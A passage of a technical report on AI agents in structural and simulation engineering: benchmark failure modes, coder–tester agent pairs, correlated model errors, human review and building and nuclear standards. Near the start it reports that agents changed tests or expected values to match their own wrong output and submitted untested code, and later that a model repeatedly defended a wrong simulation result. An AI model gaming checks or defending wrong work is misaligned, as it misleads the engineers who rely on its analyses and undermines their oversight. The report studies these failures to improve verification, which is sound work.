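- In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. Its tests passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed.
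- In 12.0%, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, instead of fixing the code. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.
- In 6.0%, the agent changed the code after testing it and submitted the untested version. One such change by GPT-5.6 Luna produced a negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible.
- In 4.4%, the test was too lenient to detect a meaningful error. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

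The first two kinds occurred together in 55.0% of the wrong submissions. Checking that the bracket's support forces add up to the load would be of the second kind, as were most of the behavioural checks on SimuLean's factory models. More varied tests would help with both, but much less when the tests and the code share an error, because the agent would calculate every new expected result from the same misunderstanding.

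Untested changes are the easiest to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which checks that the last run ended without an error but doesn't check that the agent submits the code it ran. A harness could submit the tested version itself.

These percentages don't show how much each weakness contributes to failure, because the researchers examined only wrong submissions. The correct ones may have had equally narrow tests. The labels also came from language models. Three models agreed on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest.

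### A separate coder and tester

These findings led the researchers to try splitting the work between two agents:

1. The coder writes the function and can run it up to three times before handing over a version.
2. The tester has its own conversation. It gets the task description and a compiled version of the function, which it can run but whose source code it can't read. It writes tests from the description.
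3. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves, and revises the function.
4. The tester keeps its tests and runs them again on each new version, although it may rewrite or remove some.
5. Only the tester can submit.

When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. The tester approved all 85 submissions, of which 79 were right and 6 were wrong. With the roles reversed, Pass³ was 84.7% and 10 submissions were wrong.

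A task on hyperelasticity, the behaviour of rubber-like materials, shows how the tester can help. Fable, the coder, had to write the solver without ready-made helper functions. Its first version matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but when Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, 7 of its 15 tests failed. Astra's feedback led Fable to correct the tangent, the matrix that describes how the forces change with the displacements, and the number of failures fell to four.

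Astra next moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the functions that describe displacement within an element. The third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark.

The six wrong submissions from the better pairing came from two tasks, both involving the Specht element, a triangular element for thin plates. One of these tasks was to write the element's shape functions. In a single pass, the 15 models solved it in 4 of 75 attempts, and the pair solved it in one of five. In a separate part of the study, Fable's tests for this task accepted the reference program and rejected the prepared faulty ones every time. Fable still approved four wrong versions as the tester in the pair, so catching prepared faults doesn't guarantee that a model will catch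 the faults another model makes.

### Why independence helps

Language models that see faulty code tend to repeat its mistakes in the tests they write. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone exposed 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code exposed only 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw a faulty program, only 2.98% of their tests failed on it and passed on the corrected version.

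These results support hiding the source code from the tester. The independent tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, but Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to expose.

Using a different model removes some of the shared errors, but not all. Aerospace and other high-assurance fields have long faced the same problem with human programmers. A classic experiment by Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs,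 the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. The Specht element may be an example of this overlap, since nearly every model got it wrong.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking worked best when the checker came from a different model family from the model being checked. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written.

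*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so part of the gain may come from the different model being a stronger reviewer rather than from its independence.

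Even when separate agents write and test the code, they read the same request, so an ambiguous one, such as the request about doubled demand in the factory models, can mislead both.

### Whether the second agent or the extra computing helps

The coder–tester pair's high score doesn't yet prove that two agents are better than one. Neither Fable nor Astra was run alone in SimpleAgent, so the pair's score can only be compared with their scores from single passes, in which they couldn't run code. Opus 5's Pass³ rose by 11 percentage points when it worked alone in SimpleAgent, while Fable's rose by only 5 when it wrote code with Astra as its tester.

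Fable got 74 of 85 attempts right alone in a single pass and 75 with a tester. Its Pass³ rose mainly because the failures fell on three tasks instead of four. Astra improved more, from 70 to 79, but some or all of that gain could have come from running its code. The better pair cost $65.72 for 85 runs, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 alone in SimpleAgent.

On other tasks, many gains from using several agents shrink or disappear when a single model gets more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with 123 comparisons in which a group of agents had beaten one quick answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the group's lead disappeared when the single model could produce several answers and combine them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents match or beat groups on questions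 that need several reasoning steps when both use the same number of thinking tokens.

This evidence mostly concerns question answering and debate, so it doesn't apply directly to engineering analysis. Discussion can't add information about the answer when every agent has the same text and no outside feedback, but a tester gets new information by running a program on a new mesh. A single agent could run the same test, though it's an open question whether it would come up with it.

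Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison with equal amounts of computing. A good version would test Astra alone, Astra as both coder and tester in separate conversations, and Astra with Fable, all with the same number of tokens. Comparing the first two would show what a separate tester adds, and comparing the last two would show what a different model adds.

### Knowing when a simulator's flaw matters

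Engineers often use programs they know are imperfect, and have to judge whether the imperfection changes the decision. Suppose a coarse mesh gives the bracket a stress of 90 MPa instead of 100 MPa. As shown earlier, this lowers the calculated failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 440. An owner who tolerates 1 in 1,000 would reject the bracket either way, but one who tolerates 1 in 200 would wrongly accept it.

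Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested 13 language models on this kind of judgement in November. Their simulator predicts how quickly a computer system responds to requests for language models, not how structures behave, but the decision has the same form. The researchers put a flaw in the simulator and looked for pairs of workloads on which the flawed version recommended the same one of four designs. The original simulator makes the same recommendation for one workload in each pair but recommends a different design for the other. The model under test can read the flawed simulator's code and results and a description of the real system, but the researchers don't tell it about the flaw.

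A model that always follows the recommendation gets 50% of these problems right. GPT-6 Astra got 95% right and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other 11 models scored between 49% and 67%. With the original simulator, every model scored at least 90%, so most could use good results but not judge flawed ones.

In about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw, the model still chose the wrong design. In one problem, the simulator gave every data transfer its own network link, although the transfers from each processor share one. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that sharing the link would raise the recommended design's response time from 2.83 to 3.03 seconds. That was still faster than the next-best design, at 3.47 seconds, so GPT-6.1 Sol correctly kept the recommendation. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw, assumed without calculating that the delays would be severe, and switched to the slower design.

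Hwang and colleagues then asked each model to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered. Across all 13 models, the reviews led models to correct 179 wrong choices and replace 50 correct ones with wrong ones. Results varied widely, from 31 corrections and 10 new errors for GPT-5.6 Sol to 17 corrections and 15 new errors for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of the benefit may come from the additional computing, since the models could also open files they had skipped earlier.

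Telling a model to look for problems can also make it reject good results. When prompted to check the simulator's code before choosing, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly replaced 59 of 87 bad recommendations, up from 34, but kept only 60 of 87 good ones, down from 76. An engineer who asks a model to criticise a finished analysis should therefore also ask the model how much each flaw would change the result.

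### How errors add up over several steps

A toolchain gives the right answer only if every step is right, or if something later corrects the mistake. Suppose that the bracket analysis has five steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95⁵ = 0.77

so nearly one analysis in four would contain an error. To bring the overall chance up to 95%, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

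However, errors at different steps may not be independent. With a success rate of 95% per step, anywhere from 75% to 95% of the analyses could be completely correct. The share is 75% if no run has more than one error, and 95% if all the errors fall in the same runs, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request at the start.

Opus 5 succeeded in 85.9% of its attempts with SimpleAgent. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would have solved 63% of tasks on all three attempts (0.859³). The actual figure, called Pass³, was 77.1%, because the failures were concentrated in four tasks.

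The reliability of a chain depends on how often each step succeeds when all the earlier steps were right. This rate can differ from the step's average success rate over whole runs, because models make more mistakes after an earlier mistake of their own. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20% and 48% of the failures in three agent benchmarks resemble this pattern. Averaging over whole runs therefore overstates the chance of a first error. Testing each step separately with correct inputs understates it, because this misses errors in passing results between steps, such as giving a peak stress to a fatigue code that requires a stress range.

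An agent's reliability depends as much on whether it corrects its mistakes as on how often it makes them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on general research questions. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model classified the runs. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

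Checking each step before starting the next gives an early mistake less time to spread. In Paimon, Park and colleagues' system for simulating atoms, several language model calls vote on each subtask. They review either the script before the job starts or the results before the subtask ends, depending on the program. They can approve the work, reject it or send it back with comments. Still, 4 of Paimon's 30 full runs had a silent error.

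Such checks help more when they are more independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check finds four in five of the mistakes at each step of the bracket analysis and the agent corrects them. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and all five succeed 95% of the time. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the mistakes, it misses those and finds four in five of the rest, or two in five overall. Each step then succeeds 97% of the time, and the whole analysis succeeds only 86% of the time.

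## What engineers catch when they review the results

When a language model and the model checking it misinterpret a problem in the same way, the remaining safeguard is a person who reads the analysis. An engineer may know things missing from both models' inputs, such as the load a bracket carries or how similar brackets have failed. How much this review helps depends on how many errors the engineer misses. The evidence on that is indirect, and much of it is about mistakes people made in their own analyses.

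### Errors that a beginner could not see

*False Summit and Silent Drift*, published in June 2026, describes the work of a researcher who had studied electrical engineering but never fluid flow or heat transfer. The researcher used MOOSE, with help from language models, to simulate a tube furnace in which methane reacts on copper foil and leaves graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. One series of attempts used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and another used Claude Opus 4.6. No run converged when the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, so the researcher added the physics in six stages, each with a numerical check chosen in advance.

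In the study, a "false summit" is a simulation that converges and looks right but solves the wrong equations. In one case, both assistants used ∇·(uY) to calculate how the flow carries methane, where u is the gas velocity and Y is methane's share of the mass. The correct expression, ∇·(ρuY), includes the density ρ, which matters here because it falls about fourfold as the gas heats from 300 to 1,273 K. The wrong expression made methane disappear around the foil, where the reaction should use it up. The result still looked like ordinary chemistry in the most extreme variant, in which methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value.

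A run with the reaction switched off exposes this error, because the methane share should then be the same at both ends of the tube. To find the cause, the researcher had to read MOOSE's documentation and code and work out which equation each component solves.

The second false success was harder to detect. In the simulation, graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second, although published reaction rates imply a time of around 100 seconds. The coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude Opus 4.6 defended it three times, citing the speed of the reaction relative to the flow. A manual, term-by-term check of the equations eventually revealed that the formula for gas density was inverted, along with several other errors.

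Silent drift is the study's name for a wrong value that passes unnoticed from stage to stage. GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and the error survived 13 more prompts. The check at that stage compared the speed in the middle of the tube with the speed at the inlet, and this ratio is the same for any inlet speed. A hand calculation would have found the error. The gas flow is 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard conditions (760 torr and 273 K), the furnace runs at 0.8 torr, and the tube's cross-section is 5.07 cm²:

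v = 100.5 × (760 / 0.8) × (300 / 273) / (60 × 5.07) ≈ 345 cm/s

The same formula gives 14.6 m/s when 1,273 K replaces 300 K, so GPT probably used the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature.

The check also tested whether the speed in the middle was twice the inlet speed. That factor is right for a round pipe, but it should be 1.5 in the flat, two-dimensional geometry that the study describes.

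The study concludes that reviewers can see such errors only above a "knowledge threshold", which is higher than the task seems to require. Someone who can run the software and roughly follow the equations may still be below it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one researcher, one furnace and 71 prompts, and the same researcher classified the failures. No expert reviewed the same simulations, so the study can't show what an expert would have noticed. The errors eventually came to light, mostly through comparison with an independent number or a published equation, so having something to compare with may matter as much as expertise.

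### Interviews and trials at GKN Aerospace

For *Systematic Design and Integration of Large Language Model Tools for Engineering Analysis* (2025), Krüger and Lundahl interviewed nine engineers at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components in Sweden. Several wanted the engineer to stay in charge and to see what the program does before it runs. A specialist in fatigue life warned that people tend to trust a tool too much once they have it, and that in aerospace even a couple of missed errors are too many. But an engineer who automates design methods spent most of the time persuading colleagues to trust new tools at all. Both could be right if engineers who are reluctant to adopt a tool become careless once they use it.

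Another engineer said that people currently change the input variables at the top of each run script by hand. This is tedious, but it makes someone look at every number. An agent that fills in the script removes that informal check.

Krüger and Lundahl built a tool that answers questions about finite element results by writing Python code. It shows the engineer the code and waits for approval before running it. The best version gave one wrong answer in 150 attempts at 30 questions with known answers. Two engineers who already knew the underlying Python library then tried the tool on tasks they chose. Both said they would use it, and one liked that it asks before it runs anything.

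The two engineers judged that the tool solved most of these tasks, so any wrong answer they did not notice would have counted as a success. The trial therefore shows that engineers like the approval step, but it does not show that they catch errors with it.

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports a later trial at the same company, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 prepared the loads for a strength analysis of the structure at the rear of a jet engine. The new load data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. A new file format and new names for two points would have caused loud errors. The switch to imperial units and the engine manufacturer's request to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04 would have caused silent ones.

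Nobody notices an error as small as a missing factor of 1.04 in a stress plot. On the bracket, it would lower the calculated stress from 100 MPa to about 96 MPa and the failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 170.

Two engineers supervised the agent in different ways. The first approved a seven-step plan, let the agent finish, and then inspected the script and the output files. The second, who had not worked with agents before, asked for one step at a time and checked each result. Both got the same correct loads. The agent also passed ten more runs on the same task.

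However, neither engineer had to catch anything, because the agent found all four changes itself. When working with the first engineer, it also listed them in its plan. The trial therefore can't show which style of supervision catches more errors. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call for a controlled study that compares engineers with and without an agent. They also worry that supervising an agent could become exhausting, which they say is already happening in software engineering.

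Language models could take over part of the review, but this also creates work for engineers. In an earlier thesis at GKN, *Supporting the generation of engineering analysis reports with Large Language Models*, the versions that found a large share of the errors in analysis reports also raised a lot of false alarms. An engineer has to check each one, and may start to ignore the alarms altogether.

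### How often engineers make such mistakes themselves

None of these trials measured over-reliance, since that requires known errors for the engineers to find. The closest measurements come from round-robin studies, in which several people analyse the same structure independently. These studies measure how often engineers make mistakes in their own analyses.

In *The FENET plate/shell fabrication procedural benchmark and "round robin" exercise*, Wood (2005) describes how ten contributors from industry, universities and a software company analysed three welded steel details with their usual methods. For each of the first two details, about half of the contributors submitted results that suggested a modelling error. Some had misread how the part was held, some had reported the wrong numbers, and some had taken stresses from points where the calculated stress is meaningless.

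The third detail was a lap joint, two overlapping plates that a force pulls apart. Because the plates are offset, the pull bends them, and the bending changes as the joint straightens, so the analysis has to update the shape as the load grows. Eight of the ten contributors missed this. An engineer who makes this planning error in their own analysis probably won't notice it in an agent's.

Wood points out that some contributors had not compared their stresses with a hand calculation, which would have exposed errors before they sent in their results. For the lap joint, the first such calculation only requires dividing the 15 kN force by the cross-sectional area of the plate, which is 100 mm wide and 15 mm thick. This gives an average stress of 10 MPa away from the joint.

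The contributors agreed most on overall deflections and least on local stresses, including those next to the welds. This matters for fatigue because cracks usually start at welds. Hultgren, Khurshid and colleagues (2021) organised a similar exercise in Sweden to find out why estimates of the fatigue life of welded box structures vary. Experience seems to reduce variation. Scudelari de Macedo (2020) found little variation between finite element models built by experts, but suggests there may be more between those built by advanced beginners.

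The probability of failure also depends on the analyst. In *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction*, Glickman and Romero (2017) note that experts who solve the same test problem tend to reach clearly different predictions, often with uncertainty ranges that exclude the other experts' answers. In an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, analysts used four measurements to estimate how likely a beam was to bend beyond a set limit. Glickman and Romero traced the differences in the analysts' answers to the methods they chose, and those choices to their assumptions. A difference between a reviewer's probability and the agent's is therefore a reason to look further, but not necessarily a sign of an error.

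Results from ten volunteers in 2005, some of them probably short of time, can't establish an error rate for the profession. The volunteers' tasks also differ too much from those in the recent benchmarks to compare their results with those of language models. But the human error rate is clearly not zero, and agents have also exposed errors in human work, including the published workshop model in SimuLean and the reference scripts in MecEng.

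### The loss of the Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were lowering it for a test. The base was a cluster of large hollow cells with small triangular spaces between them. These spaces were open at the top and filled with water, and one of the walls around them gave way.

Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) summarises the investigation by Statoil, the state oil company that operated the field. The designers' finite element model had 23,000 elements. In the area that failed, it gave only 53% of the correct values for shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next.

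A second error hid the first. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the rules the designers used for the wall's strength were too optimistic. The rules predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. It should have withstood 105 metres, the planned maximum of 70 multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. The total loss was about $700 million.

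The engineers did review the analysis, but they checked by hand only the locations that the software flagged as critical. The software had checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads. It underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of these walls, which made the walls unsafe and also meant that the software did not flag those locations. The formal quality assurance missed the errors too. An engineer who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position, because the agent selects what goes into the summary.

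A simple hand calculation could have raised the alarm. If water presses evenly on a wall with a span L, each end carries half of the load, so the shear force per metre of height is

V = pL / 2

where p is the water pressure. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, makes a similar point, that an engineer can often predict the critical sections from experience. The result would have been almost twice the computer's figure. After the accident, the designers went back to hand methods, and they had designed the whole replacement before the new computer results were ready.

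Calculating the force correctly would not have been enough to save the platform. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody had done. The accident shows that several layers of review can miss the same error when they all depend on the same numbers. One accident can't show how often reviews fail, because the errors that reviewers catch rarely make the news.

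### What a reviewer can see at each stage

An engineer can review an agent's work at four points, and different mistakes are visible at each. The table uses the bracket from earlier.

| Stage | What the engineer can compare it with | A mistake they can see | A mistake they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request and the drawings | A load of 40 kN instead of 50 kN | A default value that a script fills in later |
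| Choice of method | The owner's question | No fatigue calculation | FORM for a strongly curved limit state |
| Input file | The approved specification | An extra support | Seawater, if the specification never mentioned it |
| Result | The size they would expect | A deflection of half the bracket's length | A stress of 80 MPa instead of 100 MPa |

The specification is probably the best place to start, because it is short and the engineer can check each number against a source that the agent did not write. The wrong inlet velocity in the furnace would have been easiest to catch there. The missing density in the equation was a mistake in the choice of method or the input file. Neither mistake was obvious in the results.

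Input files are harder to review because of their size. The model wing, for example, has 129,000 elements, too many for anyone to read one by one. In *A Large Language Model as an Assistant for Software-Independent Structural Analytical Model*, Lee and Lee had GPT-4o answer questions about a building model, such as whether all beams without a direct connection to a column have pinned ends. With a prompt that explained the data, GPT-4o answered every review question correctly in five attempts. Without that prompt, it was right only 20% of the time. Such an assistant makes a large file much easier to search, but the engineer then relies on a second language model to read the file correctly.

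Results are the easiest to look at, but they may reveal the least unless the engineer makes an independent estimate. For the bracket, the estimate has to use the load in the owner's request, because using the load in the agent's report would confirm the wrong stress.

### Error rate times miss rate

The share of analyses that are still wrong after a review is

residual error rate = error rate × miss rate

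The miss rate is the share of wrong analyses that the reviewer accepts. If 10% of analyses are wrong and the reviewer accepts 26% of those, 2.6% of all analyses are wrong but accepted.

The share of errors that engineers miss depends on how good the model is, because a better model's remaining errors can be harder to find. In an example with invented figures, an engineer misses 10% of easy errors, such as an impossible deflection, and 90% of hard ones, such as a plausible but wrong load. If a newer model makes far fewer easy errors but just as many hard ones, the engineer will miss a larger share of its errors.

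| In 1,000 analyses | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 5 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 20 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Errors the engineer misses | 8 + 18 = 26 | 0.5 + 18 = 18.5 |
| Miss rate | 26% | 74% |
| Residual error rate | 2.6% | 1.85% |

The newer model makes 75% fewer errors, but only 29% fewer get past the engineer. If the engineer starts to trust the newer model and skims its work, missing half of the easy errors and all of the hard ones, 22.5 errors get through, nearly as many as with the older model. The MecEng results suggest that real models may be moving in this direction, since the strongest ones mostly fail silently, though engineers can easily spot some silent errors.

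A second reviewer helps less than the individual miss rates suggest, because both engineers may find the same errors hard. If they do, 17 errors per 1,000 analyses with the older model get past both engineers (0.8 easy and 16.2 hard). Multiplying the two miss rates (26% × 26%) gives an estimate of only about 7. A reviewer with different information, such as a measurement on a similar bracket, would probably help more than a second reader of the same report.

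Errors also become so rare that engineers get little practice at spotting them. An engineer who reviews 200 of the newer model's analyses a year would see five wrong ones and catch about one. They would have almost no way of knowing they had missed the other four.

Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting known errors in analyses and giving the analyses to engineers to review. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use a formula for agents that also shows how many errors to plant. If all k independent trials succeed, the true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/k), with 95% confidence. Their agent's ten successes in a row therefore support a rate of at least 74%. Supporting a rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and 99% takes 299. A group of engineers would therefore have to find all of 29 planted errors to show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten.

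The planted errors should resemble the ones that current models make, because a reviewer who finds every impossible deflection may still miss most wrong loads. Some of the analyses should be correct, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses no errors. To measure over-reliance, all the engineers could receive the request, the input files and the results, and half could also receive the agent's summary and conclusions. If that half missed more errors, the summary would be making the review worse.

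## What safety-relevant engineering requires of a check

Researchers have not yet measured what share of an agent's errors engineers miss, but design rules already depend on that share being small. The rules set very low target probabilities for structural failure and rely on supervision and checking to remove serious mistakes. Some of these rules bind engineers by law or contract, while most of what professional bodies have published about language models is advice.

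### How independent the checker should be

The Eurocodes are the European standards for designing buildings and civil engineering works. The first, *EN 1990* (European Committee for Standardization [CEN], 2002), covers the principles behind the rest. It sorts structures into three consequence classes according to the harm a failure would do. For each class, it recommends a minimum reliability index and a level of checking for the calculations, drawings and specifications.

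| Consequence class | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Failure probability | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm storage buildings | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,100 | The person who prepared it |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 | Someone else, under the organisation's procedure |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 | A different organisation |

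A part can belong to a higher or lower class than the structure around it. A bracket that holds loudspeakers above a concert audience would probably belong to the top class, while the same bracket in a greenhouse would probably belong to the bottom one.

These minimum values exclude fatigue. For fatigue in medium-consequence structures, CEN gives a target β between 1.5 and 3.8 over 50 years, depending on how easily people can inspect and repair the part and how much damage it tolerates. Suppose the bracket's 500,000 cycles represent 50 years of use and its target is 3.0. The bracket fails with the correct β of 2.31 but would pass with the β of 3.43 calculated from the wrong load.

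The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert group, publishes a model code for probabilistic design. JCSS's *Reliability* also advises analysts to justify their choice of structural reliability method, for example with a second kind of calculation, and not to overestimate β by more than 5% of the target. With a target of 3.8, the allowance is 0.19, so a structure calculated to just meet the target could have about twice the target failure probability. For the bridge girder described earlier, FORM overestimated β by 1.03, which a comparison with Monte Carlo simulation would have revealed.

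### Rules that bind

CEN labels the annex that contains the consequence classes "informative", so the table above is advice, but individual countries can make it a requirement. Danish Standards' *DS/EN 1990 DK NA* (2021) does this for Denmark by giving the annex normative status.

The main text is firmer, stating that designers "shall" achieve the required reliability by following the Eurocodes and through quality management. CEN's *EN 1990* (2005), an amended edition, assumes that qualified and experienced people design the structure, with adequate supervision and quality control during design. CEN treats a design as meeting the requirements provided that these assumptions hold. An agent's unsupervised analysis would therefore not be presumed to meet them, even if every stress in it was correct.

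European countries accept the Eurocodes, including EN 1990, as a way to prove that a structure meets legal safety requirements, and clients can write them into contracts, but EN 1990 is not a law. A second generation is now replacing the first, and BSI's *EN 1990-1* (2026) is the UK edition of the revised text. The numbers in the table come from the first generation. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* reproduces part of the second generation's final draft, which still includes the assumption of adequate control and supervision.

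In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a separate checker. Its quality assurance regulation for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants, *Appendix B to Part 50*, explicitly covers stress analysis. The company must check that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, a test, or an alternative or simplified calculation. The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", although they may work for the same organisation. The company may delegate its quality assurance to contractors but remains responsible for it.

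This regulation dates from 1970 and doesn't mention AI. On a plain reading, an engineer who had a second agent check the first would not comply, because the rule requires different people, not just different software. An engineer who had a colleague repeat the calculation in another program probably would.

In mid-2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described as possibly its most consequential in a generation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, the proposal would let companies choose a streamlined set of quality assurance criteria instead of the existing ones. Companies could also change some analysis methods without the NRC review previously required, if they adopted an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty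 analysis. They would then do more of the checking of new methods themselves.

Verification means checking that a result is correct, and validation means confirming that it suits its purpose. Engineers often verify and validate a program or a type of model, but a single run can still use a wrong load.

### What institutions and regulators have said about language models

The most specific advice comes from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in London. In July 2026, it announced *Calculation models* (2026), a guide to controlling software calculations. In a companion to the guide, IStructE says that large language models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers". Once a designer issues work for review, "a competent human chartered (or professionally licensed) engineer" must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

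For the two most demanding categories of check in the UK's manual for roads and bridges, IStructE also says that the designer has to record which language model they used, and that the checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it. Many in-house tools add little to a commercial model, so two tools with different names may miss the same errors. An office that designed a bridge with Claude Code and checked it with its own tool would first have to find out whether that tool also runs on Claude.

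IStructE also tells engineers to instruct the language model not to do calculations at all, because it predicts text and makes arithmetic mistakes. It cites a ChatGPT answer from June 2025 as support. In a toolchain, a conventional solver does the arithmetic, so this reason mostly no longer applies. Subtle but serious errors are still a concern.

On IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a form that accompanies the guide, the checker confirms that the data is accurate, complete and appropriate, and that the methods are suitable and correctly applied. The first statement covers tool-use errors such as the wrong load, and a checker who had read only an agent's summary could not honestly sign it. The second covers planning errors such as a missing fatigue calculation.

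Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, published similar advice in July 2026 in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) write that responsibility for signed work "is personal and cannot be delegated to tools or systems", and that engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. An engineer who doesn't know when FORM fails should therefore not sign a β that an agent calculated with it.

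Cortis and colleagues match the amount of checking to the risk. If an engineer uses AI to tidy text, a basic review is enough. For preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. Uses that influence design decisions or safety-critical parts need formal verification and validation, a clear trail back to the source data, and independent review.

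The legal position on responsibility appears similar, at least in the UK. The law firm HCR Law explains in *AI and professional negligence* that professionals owe their clients a duty of care however they produce the work, so an error from AI can still lead to a negligence claim. Professional bodies differ in how far they enforce their own guidance. Beale & Co, another law firm, describes the surveyors' standard on AI as an enforceable obligation, while the Royal Institute of British Architects' report is only advisory.

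Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* asks whether an engineer who leaves the design to AI meets that legal requirement, but does not answer the question. It also suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. Otherwise, the profession could run short of people competent to check.

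Nuclear regulators have mostly concluded that existing rules apply. After reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, the NRC reported in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. Its web page still gave this assessment in November 2026. The page now calls the technology "super intelligence", a change that an NRC notice attributes to a September executive order. An agency official said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the difficulty is verifying qualities such as explainability. The NRC was then still considering whether it needed one central guide.

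Both applicants and regulators now use AI in reactor licensing. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a tool from Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer judged that the chapter met the standard expected of a first draft. The NRC also uses AI in its own reviews, and *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that this has shortened them by months. If an applicant and a regulator relied on the same underlying model, both could miss the same error. IStructE's rule about separate models addresses this problem.

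### Why an error rate is not a failure probability

An agent's error rate and a building's target failure probability measure different things. If 5% of an agent's analyses are wrong and the target failure probability for an office building is about 1 in 14,000, it doesn't follow that the agent is 700 times too unreliable.

A target failure probability describes how often loads would exceed strength in a correctly analysed structure, given that both vary. It excludes gross errors, such as a wrong load or a forgotten fatigue calculation. In an annex to EN 1990, CEN explains that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the design method does not consider, so the reliability index β "does not necessarily provide an indication of the actual frequency of structural failure". CEN calls the probabilities notional and uses them mainly to set safety factors and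 compare structures. Its supervision and inspection measures, however, "aim to eliminate failures due to gross errors".

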